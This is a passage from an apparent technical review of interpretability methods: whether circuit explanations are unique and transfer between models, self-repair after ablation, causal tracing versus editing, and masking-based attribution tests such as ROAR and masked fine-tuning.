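This guarantee fails when the outputs match only approximately. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear transformation relates their final activations. In their construction, each model clusters inputs that have the same answer, but the two models arrange the clusters differently. As both models become more certain of the same answers, the divergence approaches zero while the arrangements remain just as different. Two models can also both come arbitrarily close to a perfect loss and still differ in this way. In practice, the researchers found some image classifiers that performed about equally well but had very different activations. They also define a stricter measure of distance between output distributions, which guarantees similar activations when it is small.

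### Many circuits fit the same model

Even a single model can have several explanations that all pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They tried every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently read as logic gates in 535.8 ways. When they instead started from two candidate algorithms, both fit the network's internal states perfectly, in 159 different placements.

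As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. These are toy networks, and a circuit that can compute XOR alone isn't necessarily what the full network relies on. But the researchers used versions of tests that others apply to language models, and these tests could not single out one explanation.

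Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2, an early language model. The model had to identify which of two people mentioned in a sentence is receiving something. After finding one circuit that did this, the researchers searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections. They share only 96, or 4.1% of the connections found in either. Each circuit gets every test example right when the model's other connections are switched off. The researchers conclude that several mechanisms for the task coexist when the model runs normally. But the search, which covered more than 30,000 connections, may instead have assembled a working circuit that the intact model doesn't use in that form.

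An experiment with whole models avoids part of this difficulty. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small language models two-step riddles. The answer to one about *The Lion King* is Scar, but solving it first requires identifying Simba. He selected 12 neurons for each riddle and overwrote their activations with values from the simpler question about the main character. This usually switched the answer to that of the first step, such as Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group switched the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so alone. Someone who found only one of these subsets might wrongly report that the answer depended on those neurons in particular.

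However, different circuits don't always mean different mechanisms. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a sequence-copying task, varying only how common the words were. The circuits looked specialized for rare or common words, but each also worked broadly on the words used to extract the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to use two separate mechanisms, and the method distinguished the two.

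So an auditor can't settle the transfer question by measuring how much the circuits of the original and modified models overlap, as some researchers do when they compare ordinary models with sparse ones. Low overlap may only reflect an unstable search. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples that define a behavior with equivalent ones can be enough to yield a substantially different circuit. An auditor should at least repeat the search on the original model to see how much the resulting circuits differ. Some differences are also harmless, because two explanations may describe the same circuit at different levels of detail, a point that *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes formally.

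### Stand-ins that match only on familiar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified versions of a model behave like the original on new kinds of input. They trained small language models on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting, to predict which bracket closes an earlier one. They then simplified the numbers that determine which earlier brackets the model attends to, for example by keeping only the few dimensions along which those numbers vary most.

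Even with only four dimensions left, the simplified model almost always matched the original's predictions on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. An auditor relying on the simplified model would have underestimated what the original could do.

Another simplification forced the model to attend to a single bracket at a time. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns, but this did not guarantee a match on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. An auditor relying on it would have overestimated the original's ability there.

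The team also trained models on Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on the new languages, although deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The gap was largest for predictions that require precise copying. When the original correctly repeated an earlier name, simplifying one attention component cut agreement to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. This is probably because the simplification keeps whatever varies most in the Java data and discards weaker signals that matter in other languages.

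These models were small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time without retraining. Retraining might close such gaps or create new ones. Still, the experiments show that near-perfect agreement on familiar inputs is weak evidence of agreement on unfamiliar ones.

A stand-in can also learn a mechanism that the original lacks. Transcoders are sparse replacements for parts of a network, trained to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a preliminary note by Olah (2025), describes a transcoder trained to imitate a network that computes absolute values. When a single data point made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a unit that memorized it, because it could then handle that point with fewer active units. The original network treated the point like any other. Penalizing differences in how the two responded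 to small input changes largely fixed the problem in this toy case. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related failure, in which the stand-in matches the original's behavior but hides its intermediate steps by replacing them with direct links from start to finish.

Such failures make a clean safety audit hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that finding no circuit for deception in a stand-in does not show that the original model has none.

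In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) ran a later and larger test, comparing 11 full-sized language models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. They calculated an attribution for each sentence by removing it, then measured how well one model's scores predicted another's using r², which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none. The median r² was 0.718 for how strongly the models preferred "yes" on the full text, 0.451 for sentence attributions, and 0.168 for single-word attributions.

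The models appear to agree more on answers than on reasons partly because they both tend to answer correctly, which alone makes their preferences correlate. When the researchers looked separately at questions whose answer was "yes" and those whose answer was "no", most of the gap disappeared. Even so, the sentences that matter to one model are only a moderate guide to those that matter to another. The models' attention patterns were nearly interchangeable, with a median r² of 0.904, but one model's attention predicted almost nothing about which sentences mattered to another.

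Most of these pairs came from separate training runs, so they probably differ more than an original and its retrained version would. The closest comparison is Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B, two releases of the same size from one developer. Their r² was 0.956 for preferences and 0.826 for the effects of removing sentences, and the second figure was the highest of any pair. If retrained models behave similarly, many explanations will transfer, but an auditor can't assume that any particular one does.

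### Testing transfer by prediction

An explanation transfers if it correctly predicts how the original model responds to new inputs and interventions, even if other explanations do so too. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation needs only to predict and help control a model, and that several may do so equally well. Such an explanation is usually enough for an audit, because two explanations that make the same predictions about the audited behavior lead to the same conclusion about it.

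*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a way to make the criterion precise. A researcher states which questions the explanation should answer, how often each kind of question comes up, and how to score errors. Applied to transfer, the error is

E = average of D(e(q), M(q)) over questions q,

where e(q) is the response that the explanation predicts, M(q) is the original model's actual response and D measures the difference. A question can be a new input or an intervention, such as removing a sentence. Everything depends on the choice of questions. "The model praises nervous users" has an error of zero for the original essay chatbot if every author in the questions is nervous, and fails for every calm author.

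Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a test of this kind to score the reasons that language models give for their own answers. A model might read a description of a patient, judge whether the patient has heart disease, and explain its judgment. A second model then predicts what the first will answer about a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is

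gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair usually differed in no more than two features. The researchers measured an explanation's gain as the share of errors it removed, so raising accuracy from 80% to 86% is a gain of 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with average gains between 11% and 37%.

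The study tested whether explanations hold for the model that produced them, but the same method would work for transfer, with an auditor using the modified model's explanations to predict the original's answers. As a control, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain from explanations fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, leaving about nine-tenths of it. A sensible explanation from almost any capable model is therefore quite useful, and a good score for the modified model's explanations would not by itself show that the two models share a mechanism. The auditor should check whether those explanations predict the original's answers better than an unrelated model's explanations do.

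The average can also hide serious failures. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let a car continue toward four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The gain was also much lower for moral dilemmas (6.0%) than for diabetes cases (42.8%). An auditor should therefore report results for the audited behavior separately and use inputs chosen to bring it out, because a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 responses would hardly affect the score in a random sample.

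Mayne and colleagues changed only the inputs and asked for one of two answers. To test an explanation of a model's internals, the auditor also has to intervene inside the original model. If a circuit in the modified model suggests that some component triggers flattery, the auditor has to find the corresponding component in the original, predict what switching it off will do, and then run the test. If the original has no corresponding component, the explanation may still predict the original's outputs, but the auditor has no evidence that it describes how the original produces them.

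## Removing parts of a network with and without retraining

Ablating part of a network while keeping the weights fixed is equivalent to silencing, and training the network further without that part is equivalent to a lesion. As with the rats, the two methods can lead to different conclusions about what the part does.

### How later layers make up for a missing one

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from a running total and adds the result to it. Attention layers bring in information from earlier words, and each contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Layers called MLPs sit between the attention layers and process each word's information separately. At the end, the model converts the total into a score, called a logit, for every possible next word. A word with a higher logit has a higher probability.

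Because the layers' outputs add up, researchers can calculate how much each layer contributes directly to the logit of the answer. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that removing a layer often lowered this logit by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though removal could also disrupt later layers. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

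1. They ran the model normally and recorded each layer's direct contribution to the logit of its top answer.
2. They ran it again, but replaced the output of one layer with that layer's output on an unrelated prompt. They did this with 15 different prompts to average out the noise.
3. They compared the contributions of all later layers with those in the normal run.

In one example, removing attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more, which the researchers named the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the top answer also lowered it less. These changes were largest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Other researchers had suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused such self-repair, but this model was trained without dropout.

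Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and tested several families of models on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

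Part of the self-repair came from normalization. Before computing the logits, the model divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the total, so what remains has more influence on the logits. This made up for very roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution. Another part came from small groups of neurons that normally counteract the head and did so less when it was removed. Rushing and Nanda thought a single explanation unlikely, and warned that some self-repair may only be a side effect of putting a model into a state that no real input would produce.

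Self-repair makes a part look less important than it is, whereas silencing Nif made Nif look too important to the finches' song. Self-repair can also hide the backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports results for two ways of distinguishing eight known backup heads in GPT-2 Small from other heads. Switching off one head at a time in the intact model scored 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measuring how much each head's importance grew after the main heads were removed scored 0.94. An auditor who only removes one part at a time could therefore underestimate both the main heads and their backups.

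### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the later parts that seem to "repair" a removal were already opposing the missing part before it was removed. Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, and a later head B subtracts 60% of whatever A adds. Together they add 0.8. If a researcher removes A, B subtracts nothing, so the logit drops by only 0.8 instead of 2. B seems to have repaired 60% of the damage, but it followed the same rule before and after the removal. Ahmad and colleagues call a part like B a counterweight.

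An ordinary ablation compares only two states, so it can't show whether B follows a constant rule or switches on when A fails. The researchers therefore varied the strength of A's signal. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single detail, and had the models judge each statement. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. Setting such a neuron's activation to a value v gives it the dose

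λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where m is the midpoint between its activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement.

On this scale, common ablations give inconsistent doses. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so m = 4. For the true statement, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of 2(4 − 0)/(−4) = −2, which pushes the activation well past its value for "false". For the false statement, the dose is +2, which strengthens the signal for the correct verdict instead of removing it. If the activations were 5 and 3, the same ablation would give doses of −4 and +4. Only setting the neuron to 4 removes the signal in every case.

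At each dose, the researchers then measured the contribution of later components. They replaced a component's activation with the one it would have on the partner statement and recorded how much the preference for the correct verdict fell. For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the dose. The slope γ is negative for counterweights and positive for relays, which pass the signal on. A backup that switched on only when the signal disappeared would put a bend in the line. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½, where the typical error was 9% of a component's range. Of 81 later components, 52 were counterweights, 16 were relays, and 13 had no reliable slope. One counterweight in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lowered the preference for the correct verdict by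 5.7 logits in the normal model, but as the researchers reduced the dose, its effect reversed and reached an increase of 8.7 logits.

If this account is right, an auditor can look for the supposed backups in the intact model, where they are already active. The alignment between a component's weights and the output of the main neurons roughly predicted the size of the component's slope. Results from different ablation studies are also hard to compare, because each method gives a different dose to each input.

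Counterweights may not explain all self-repair. The researchers tested only one true-or-false task in detail, and they chose components whose outputs favored or suppressed words related to truth. In GPT-2 Small, on the task where backup heads were first noticed, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test followed the law. All seven were counterweights, which leaves three heads unexplained.

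In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) divided the total effect by source. They removed ten heads that GPT-2 XL uses to retrieve a name from earlier in a sentence, and the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Heads that normally suppress the answer contributed 0.32 by suppressing it less, all other heads and MLP layers contributed 0.51, and normalization contributed 0.14. The 0.32 fits the counterweight account well. The 0.51 could come from more counterweights, true backups or both, and only varying the dose would distinguish these possibilities.

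Self-repair also depends on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after removing parts that contributed 0.5 logits. The smallest model (410 million parameters) made up the whole loss, while the largest (12 billion) still lost 0.38 logits. An auditor who uses a small model as a stand-in for a large one could therefore wrongly conclude that a part hardly matters. Similar outputs can also hide internal changes. When the researchers very coarsely rounded the weights of ten heads in the smallest model, those heads contributed 1.70 logits less, but the final output fell by only 0.54.

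### Retraining after removal

In all these experiments, the weights of the remaining parts stayed fixed. If training continues after the removal, the network can learn the task again. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested this on three small language models they had trained to pick out names of people, places and organizations. They ranked all neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the models on the same task.

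In DistilBERT, the removal cut the F1 score (1 is perfect) from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining for two passes through the training data raised it to 0.915, and eight passes raised it to 0.928. The concept also seemed to move between layers. Before the removal, the last of the six layers had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names, at 22%. After retraining, its share was 9%, and layer 4 had the largest, at 20%. In GPT-2, the concept spread fairly evenly across the layers.

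Many of the neurons that began responding to place names after retraining had already responded to something similar. One in DistilBERT originally responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After retraining it still did, but responded most strongly to "Maltese" and "Malaysian". An auditor who used a map of the model made before retraining would look for place names in the wrong layer, even though the model performs almost as well as before.

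The evidence that performance recovered is stronger than the evidence that the concept moved to other layers. Lo and colleagues measured what neurons respond to, which doesn't prove that the model uses those neurons. They had also removed the most responsive neurons, many of them in the last layer, so that layer's share might have fallen even if nothing had moved. They did not give an intact copy of the model the same extra training, which was probably improving DistilGPT2 anyway, since its score fell only from 0.434 to 0.385 and then rose to 0.507. The retraining data were also full of place names, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a removed concept would return during training on unrelated text.

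A network can also learn a task without a part that it would normally use. For *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) built software to switch off parts of a network throughout training. Their small transformers learned to label an image by finding a matching one earlier in the sequence and copying its label. In a fully trained network, removing the strongest of the eight heads in the second layer lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other single head had almost no effect. The researchers then trained new networks with only one of those eight heads active from the start. Whichever head they kept, the network learned the task almost perfectly, though more slowly. The task therefore didn't require the division of work among heads that they had found by ablating the finished network.

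Removing a part during training can also do lasting harm. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied attention heads that link grammatically related words in BERT, an older language model. These heads normally appear suddenly, and the model's grammatical abilities improve soon afterwards. When the researchers penalized this kind of attention throughout training, those abilities never developed. Penalizing it for only the first 3,000 steps made the model slightly better for a while. But if the penalty lasted beyond about 6,000 steps, when the model had begun to find another strategy, the heads still hadn't developed properly long after the penalty ended. The researchers also warn that a part can look essential when ablated from a finished model merely because the rest of the model has become entangled with it.

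### Where a fact sits and where an edit works

The clearest conflict between the results of brief and lasting changes to language models concerns where the models store facts. Causal tracing uses brief changes to locate them. In one example, a model gave "Seattle" a probability of 92% as the location of the Space Needle. Adding noise to the model's representation of the words "Space Needle" reduced this to 0.1%. Researchers then copy the activations of a few neighboring layers from the normal run into the noisy one. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those layers carried information about the fact.

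A method called ROME makes a lasting edit by rewriting the weights of a single MLP layer so that the model gives a different answer. Its developers used average tracing results to choose the layer. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work best there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They traced each fact, tried to replace it with a false one at each of nine layers, and found that the edits worked no better where tracing had located the fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Across four editing methods and several other goals, including erasing and strengthening facts, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. It helped most in an artificial task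 designed to resemble tracing.

A researcher who used only tracing or only editing could be confident about where a model stores a fact, but the two methods can point to different layers. Tracing might place a fact in layer 17, while a successful edit at layer 6 suggests that the fact is stored there. Hase and colleagues conclude that the methods measure different things. Tracing shows where information about a fact is present when the model runs, and editing shows where a change can override it. With the editing method ROME, average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Success with some of the other editing methods varied more, but tracing still added little to the explanation.

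The comparison with lesions is imperfect because the rest of the model does not adapt after a ROME edit. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes an experiment that does involve training. The researchers first used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B that seemed to represent truthfulness. Pushing the activations of these heads in a fixed direction made answers more truthful, and doing the same to random heads worked much less well. But when the researchers used training to find the best edit, 16 random heads worked about as well as the selected ones, and as well as fine-tuning attention weights throughout the model. Editing a single head also worked for 5 of 24 randomly chosen heads. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a behavior originates where the edit was made.

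Other researchers attribute more of the problem to tracing. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that methods based on a model's output tend to find the parts that turn a fact into an answer and miss those that look it up, so edits based on these methods are less robust. On this view, a better way of locating facts could still guide editing. Tracing results can also change with the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording.

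Sometimes the two methods agree. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested models that generate text by filling in masked words. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing results were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked across a much wider range of layers. These figures compare whole layers, so even the LLaDA result doesn't contradict Hase's finding that tracing an individual fact barely helps predict where editing it will succeed.

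None of these studies has an independent record of where the model stores a fact. *LACUNA* (2026) provides one with a testbed that sets the storage location before the model is trained on the data, so researchers can check a method against a known answer. Until such checks exist for the behavior under audit, a developer who removes flattery by retraining one component has not shown that the flattery came from that component.

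### The three-stage test in a network

The experiment that silenced the mouse visual cortex briefly, then persistently, then briefly again could be adapted to a network as follows:

1. Switch off a part of the original model and measure how much the behavior changes.
2. Keep the part off and train the rest of the network until the behavior returns or stops improving.
3. Switch the part back on with its original weights and train the whole network further.
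4. Switch the part off again and repeat the measurement.

The training in step 3 is necessary because without it, switching the part off again would recreate the network from the end of step 2, and the result would be known in advance. The mice didn't have this problem because their brains could keep adapting once the visual cortex worked again. As before, the control is a copy that gets the same amount of training with nothing removed.

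| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The behavior does not return in step 2 | The part provides something that the rest can't learn from these data in the time given |
| It returns, but gets worse as soon as the part is back on | The rest has adapted to the part's absence, and the part's output now disrupts it |
| It returns, and the second ablation has little effect | The rest has learned another way to produce the behavior, or has only adjusted to a missing signal |
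| It returns, and the second ablation does as much damage as the first | The network relies on the part when it is available and has not kept the alternative ready |

Comparing the effects of replacing the part's output with its average and setting it to zero in step 1 would help to interpret the third result. If only setting it to zero does harm, the part is probably only permissive, like Nif in the finches. The fourth result is ambiguous too, because networks often lose skills they are no longer trained on. Repeating step 4 at several points during the training in step 3 would show how quickly the alternative disappears.

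For an audit of the original model, the first ablation is still the most relevant measurement, as long as the dose is sensible and the auditor checks for self-repair. The later steps show how much retraining can change the result. If switching off a component stops a model from flattering users, but the flattery returns in step 2, then the component mattered to the original model but doesn't explain the retrained model's flattery.

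No published experiment appears to have run the whole sequence on a network. Lo and colleagues carried out the first two steps but never restored the missing neurons. Singh and colleagues compared ablation after training with ablation throughout training, using separate networks. The BERT experiment suppressed a mechanism and then released it, but it started with an untrained model and did not suppress the mechanism a second time. Running the whole sequence would take little compute, at least for small models. Each of Lo's runs, including the initial training, the removal and the retraining, took about an hour on a single graphics card.

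## Training models to cope with masked inputs

Many attribution methods, and most tests of their accuracy, hide part of an input. If a model wasn't trained on inputs with gaps, the gap itself may affect its output, as in the film review example. Training on such inputs helps, but it also changes the model. Some researchers train a new model, some fine-tune an existing one, and one recent method corrects only the outputs and leaves the weights unchanged.

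### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of a photo of a flatworm and gave it to ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The model labeled the photo a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. Across many images, hiding a quarter of the picture made most of the model's predictions irrelevant to what remained. They called this distortion missingness bias.

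Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure it with the KL divergence, applied to how often the model predicts each class:

missingness bias = KL(P_masked || P_clean) = Σ P_masked(c) ln [P_masked(c)/P_clean(c)],

where the sum runs over all classes. P_clean(c) is the share of whole inputs that the model assigns to class c, and P_masked(c) is the share after features have been hidden at random.

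One of their examples is a brain-scan classifier that drifts toward "healthy" as more patches are hidden. Suppose that such a classifier labels 50 of 100 whole scans "tumor" and 50 "healthy". With half of each scan blacked out, it labels 10 "tumor" and 90 "healthy". The bias is then

0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ −0.16 + 0.53 = 0.37 nats.

If the split had moved only to 40% and 60%, the bias would be 0.02 nats. Some drift is reasonable, since a black patch can hide a tumor. But Sridhar and colleagues found that the drift persisted even when they did not mask the central patches, where tumors were most likely to be.

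This bias distorts attributions. Suppose the classifier gives one scan a 95% probability of showing a tumor. Hiding the patch with the tumor lowers this to 30%, and hiding an empty corner lowers it to 40%. The attributions are the drops in probability, 0.65 and 0.55, so the corner looks almost as important as the tumor, even though most of both drops may come from the classifier's reaction to black squares.

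A low bias doesn't prove that the attributions are right. If masking turned 25 "tumor" labels into "healthy" and 25 "healthy" labels into "tumor", the total for each label would stay the same and the bias would be zero, even though half of the 100 predictions had changed.

Jain and colleagues tested the consequences with LIME, an attribution method that hides many random combinations of patches and fits a simple linear model to the results. They ran it with eight colors for the hidden patches. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked patches for one color overlapped with those for another hardly more than randomly chosen patches would. Hiding the top-ranked patches also changed the model's predictions no faster than hiding random ones, so an auditor could not have told a good explanation of this model from a meaningless one.

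### Removing features and retraining from scratch

The most drastic remedy is to train a new model for every test. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed this under the name remove and retrain, or ROAR:

1. Train a classifier, and use the attribution method under test to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
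2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 50%, with the average color.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop counts in favor of the attribution method.

ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels. New models trained on images with 90% of the pixels missing reached 63.53%, so plenty of information remained. The researchers thought retraining was necessary because lost information alone could not explain the original model's drop in accuracy. Using ROAR, they found that many popular attribution methods identified important pixels no better than random guessing.

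One objection to ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that it tests a retrained model instead of the model of interest. The original loan classifier decides by postcode. If a regulator removes postcode from every application and trains a new classifier, the new one can decide by income and still be right 95% of the time. Because accuracy doesn't drop, postcode would appear unimportant under ROAR, although the original classifier reverses its decision whenever the postcode changes.

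Hooker and colleagues recognized that redundant features could have this effect, and suggested removing more and more features until accuracy suddenly falls. In the loan example, accuracy would fall suddenly once both postcode and income were removed. The regulator would learn that at least one of them is needed to predict repayment, but not which one the original model used.

They also argued that when accuracy does drop, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) weakened this argument in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* by blurring attribution maps without using the model or the image. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because blurred maps remove large, connected regions, which destroys more of a picture's content than removing scattered pixels.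 On a set of bird photos, retrained models were 71% accurate when a random half of the pixels was missing, but only 28% accurate when a random rectangle of the same total area was missing, though neither choice of pixels depended on what a model relied on. A drop in accuracy therefore shows that the removed pixels contained useful information, but not that the original model used it.

The masked regions can also reveal the correct label. If an attribution method always selects the outline of the animal, the retrained model can recognize a dog from the shape of the gap. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, avoid this by fine-tuning a single copy of the model on randomly masked inputs and using that copy to test every attribution method. They never mask a larger share of a test input than they masked during fine-tuning.

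To check their approach, they took an explanation they assumed was good and added increasing amounts of noise to produce six versions in a known order of quality. They then used each test to rank the six by removing the most important pixels first. For one attribution method on small photographs, ROAR ranked them in almost exactly the reverse order, with a rank correlation of 0.99 where −1 would be perfect. The new test scored −0.60, which was imperfect but had the correct sign. On a second image dataset, the new test scored a perfect −1, while ROAR still got the direction wrong. The new test takes less compute and is more reliable than ROAR, but its scores still come from a fine-tuned copy of the model.

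### Teaching one model to handle gaps

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, instead trained the task model itself to handle missing words. For every text in a training batch, they added a copy that kept a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words and had the same correct answer. This method, which they called counterfactual training, lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six text classification datasets. When the researchers later hid words at random, models trained this way were up to 22.9 points more accurate than models trained normally.

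Their argument for training with masked inputs is more careful than the usual one. They point out that when hiding words changes a particular trained model's output, the hidden words are the cause of the change. A model that had seen gaps in training would be a different model. They worry about where the reaction comes from. Suppose a model learns to rate single words as positive or negative, and a researcher explains each rating by replacing the word with a mask marker. Every attribution then depends on the model's output for the marker, which it never saw in training. That output reflects the model's starting weights and the random order of its training data more than anything it learned about sentiment. The attribution correctly describes what the model does when the word is gone, but people will take it as a description of what the model learned.

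Three years later, Madsen and colleagues extended the idea to every masking rate with masked fine-tuning. Leaving half of each batch unmasked was important, because training only on masked texts reduced performance on unmasked text and was often unstable. With half of each batch unmasked, the language model RoBERTa did as well on unmasked text as after plain fine-tuning, on average across 16 datasets. It needed roughly twice as much training, and the larger of two versions sometimes trained unstably on two artificial reasoning tasks.

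They also checked whether masked inputs had become familiar to the model, which earlier researchers had mostly assumed. First they ran randomly masked validation texts through the model and recorded the range of activations. For each new masked text, they then calculated how unusual its activations were and combined the results into a p-value. A value below 5% meant that the input was probably out-of-distribution. Models with ordinary fine-tuning often failed this test. Models with masked fine-tuning passed it consistently, except on a few datasets when every word was masked. Passing doesn't prove that an input is familiar, because a statistical test can reject that hypothesis but can't confirm it.

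With such a model, testing an attribution method no longer requires retraining. The researchers hid the 10% of words with the highest attributions, recalculated the attributions for the remaining words, hid the next 10%, and so on. They then measured how much lower accuracy was than when they hid random words. On a dataset of film reviews, attributions calculated by hiding one word at a time scored 51.6, compared with 12.2 for a simple method based on gradients (how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the input). Much of this gap arose because the first method separates words that support the answer from words that count against it. Without that distinction, it scored 16.6.

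Developers can also include masking from the start, as Guide Labs did in the training objective of Steerling-8B.

### Surrogates for Shapley values

Masked training is especially useful for calculating Shapley values, a kind of attribution that takes into account how features work together. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's score when the feature is revealed, over every possible order of revealing the features. Suppose that an image has two patches, A and B, and the model gives these scores:

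| Visible patches | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only A | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Only B | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the first model, revealing A adds 0.6 whether it comes first (0.7 − 0.1) or second (0.9 − 0.3), so its Shapley value is 0.6. The same calculation gives B a value of 0.2.

Only one of the four scores comes from a whole image. With 20 patches there would be more than a million combinations, and only one would be the whole image. So a Shapley value depends almost entirely on how a model handles missing patches.

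*Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) considers two ways to prepare a model for masked inputs. One is to train it with random masking from the start, but this can't explain a model already trained without masking. The other is to fine-tune a copy, called a surrogate. For each training example, the researchers choose how many patches to hide, with every number equally likely, and then choose the patches at random.

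A surrogate can be used to explain an existing model, but the explanation may not transfer to that model. In the table, the two models give the whole image the same score, yet the second model's Shapley values are 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B, the reverse of the first model's. If the second model were a surrogate for the first, comparing them on whole images would show perfect agreement even though their explanations were reversed. The original's own scores on masked images can't show whether the explanation transfers, because avoiding those scores was the reason for training a surrogate.

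### Correcting only the outputs

Sridhar and colleagues question whether all this training is necessary. Their method, MCal, freezes the model and applies a linear correction to its output scores. If f(x) is the list of scores, one for each class, the corrected scores are

R(f(x)) = W f(x) + b,

where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. For a brain-scan classifier with four classes, W and b contain only 20 numbers.

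To fit them, the researchers take pairs of inputs, one whole (x) and one masked (x′). They minimize

L = average of −ln q(ŷ),

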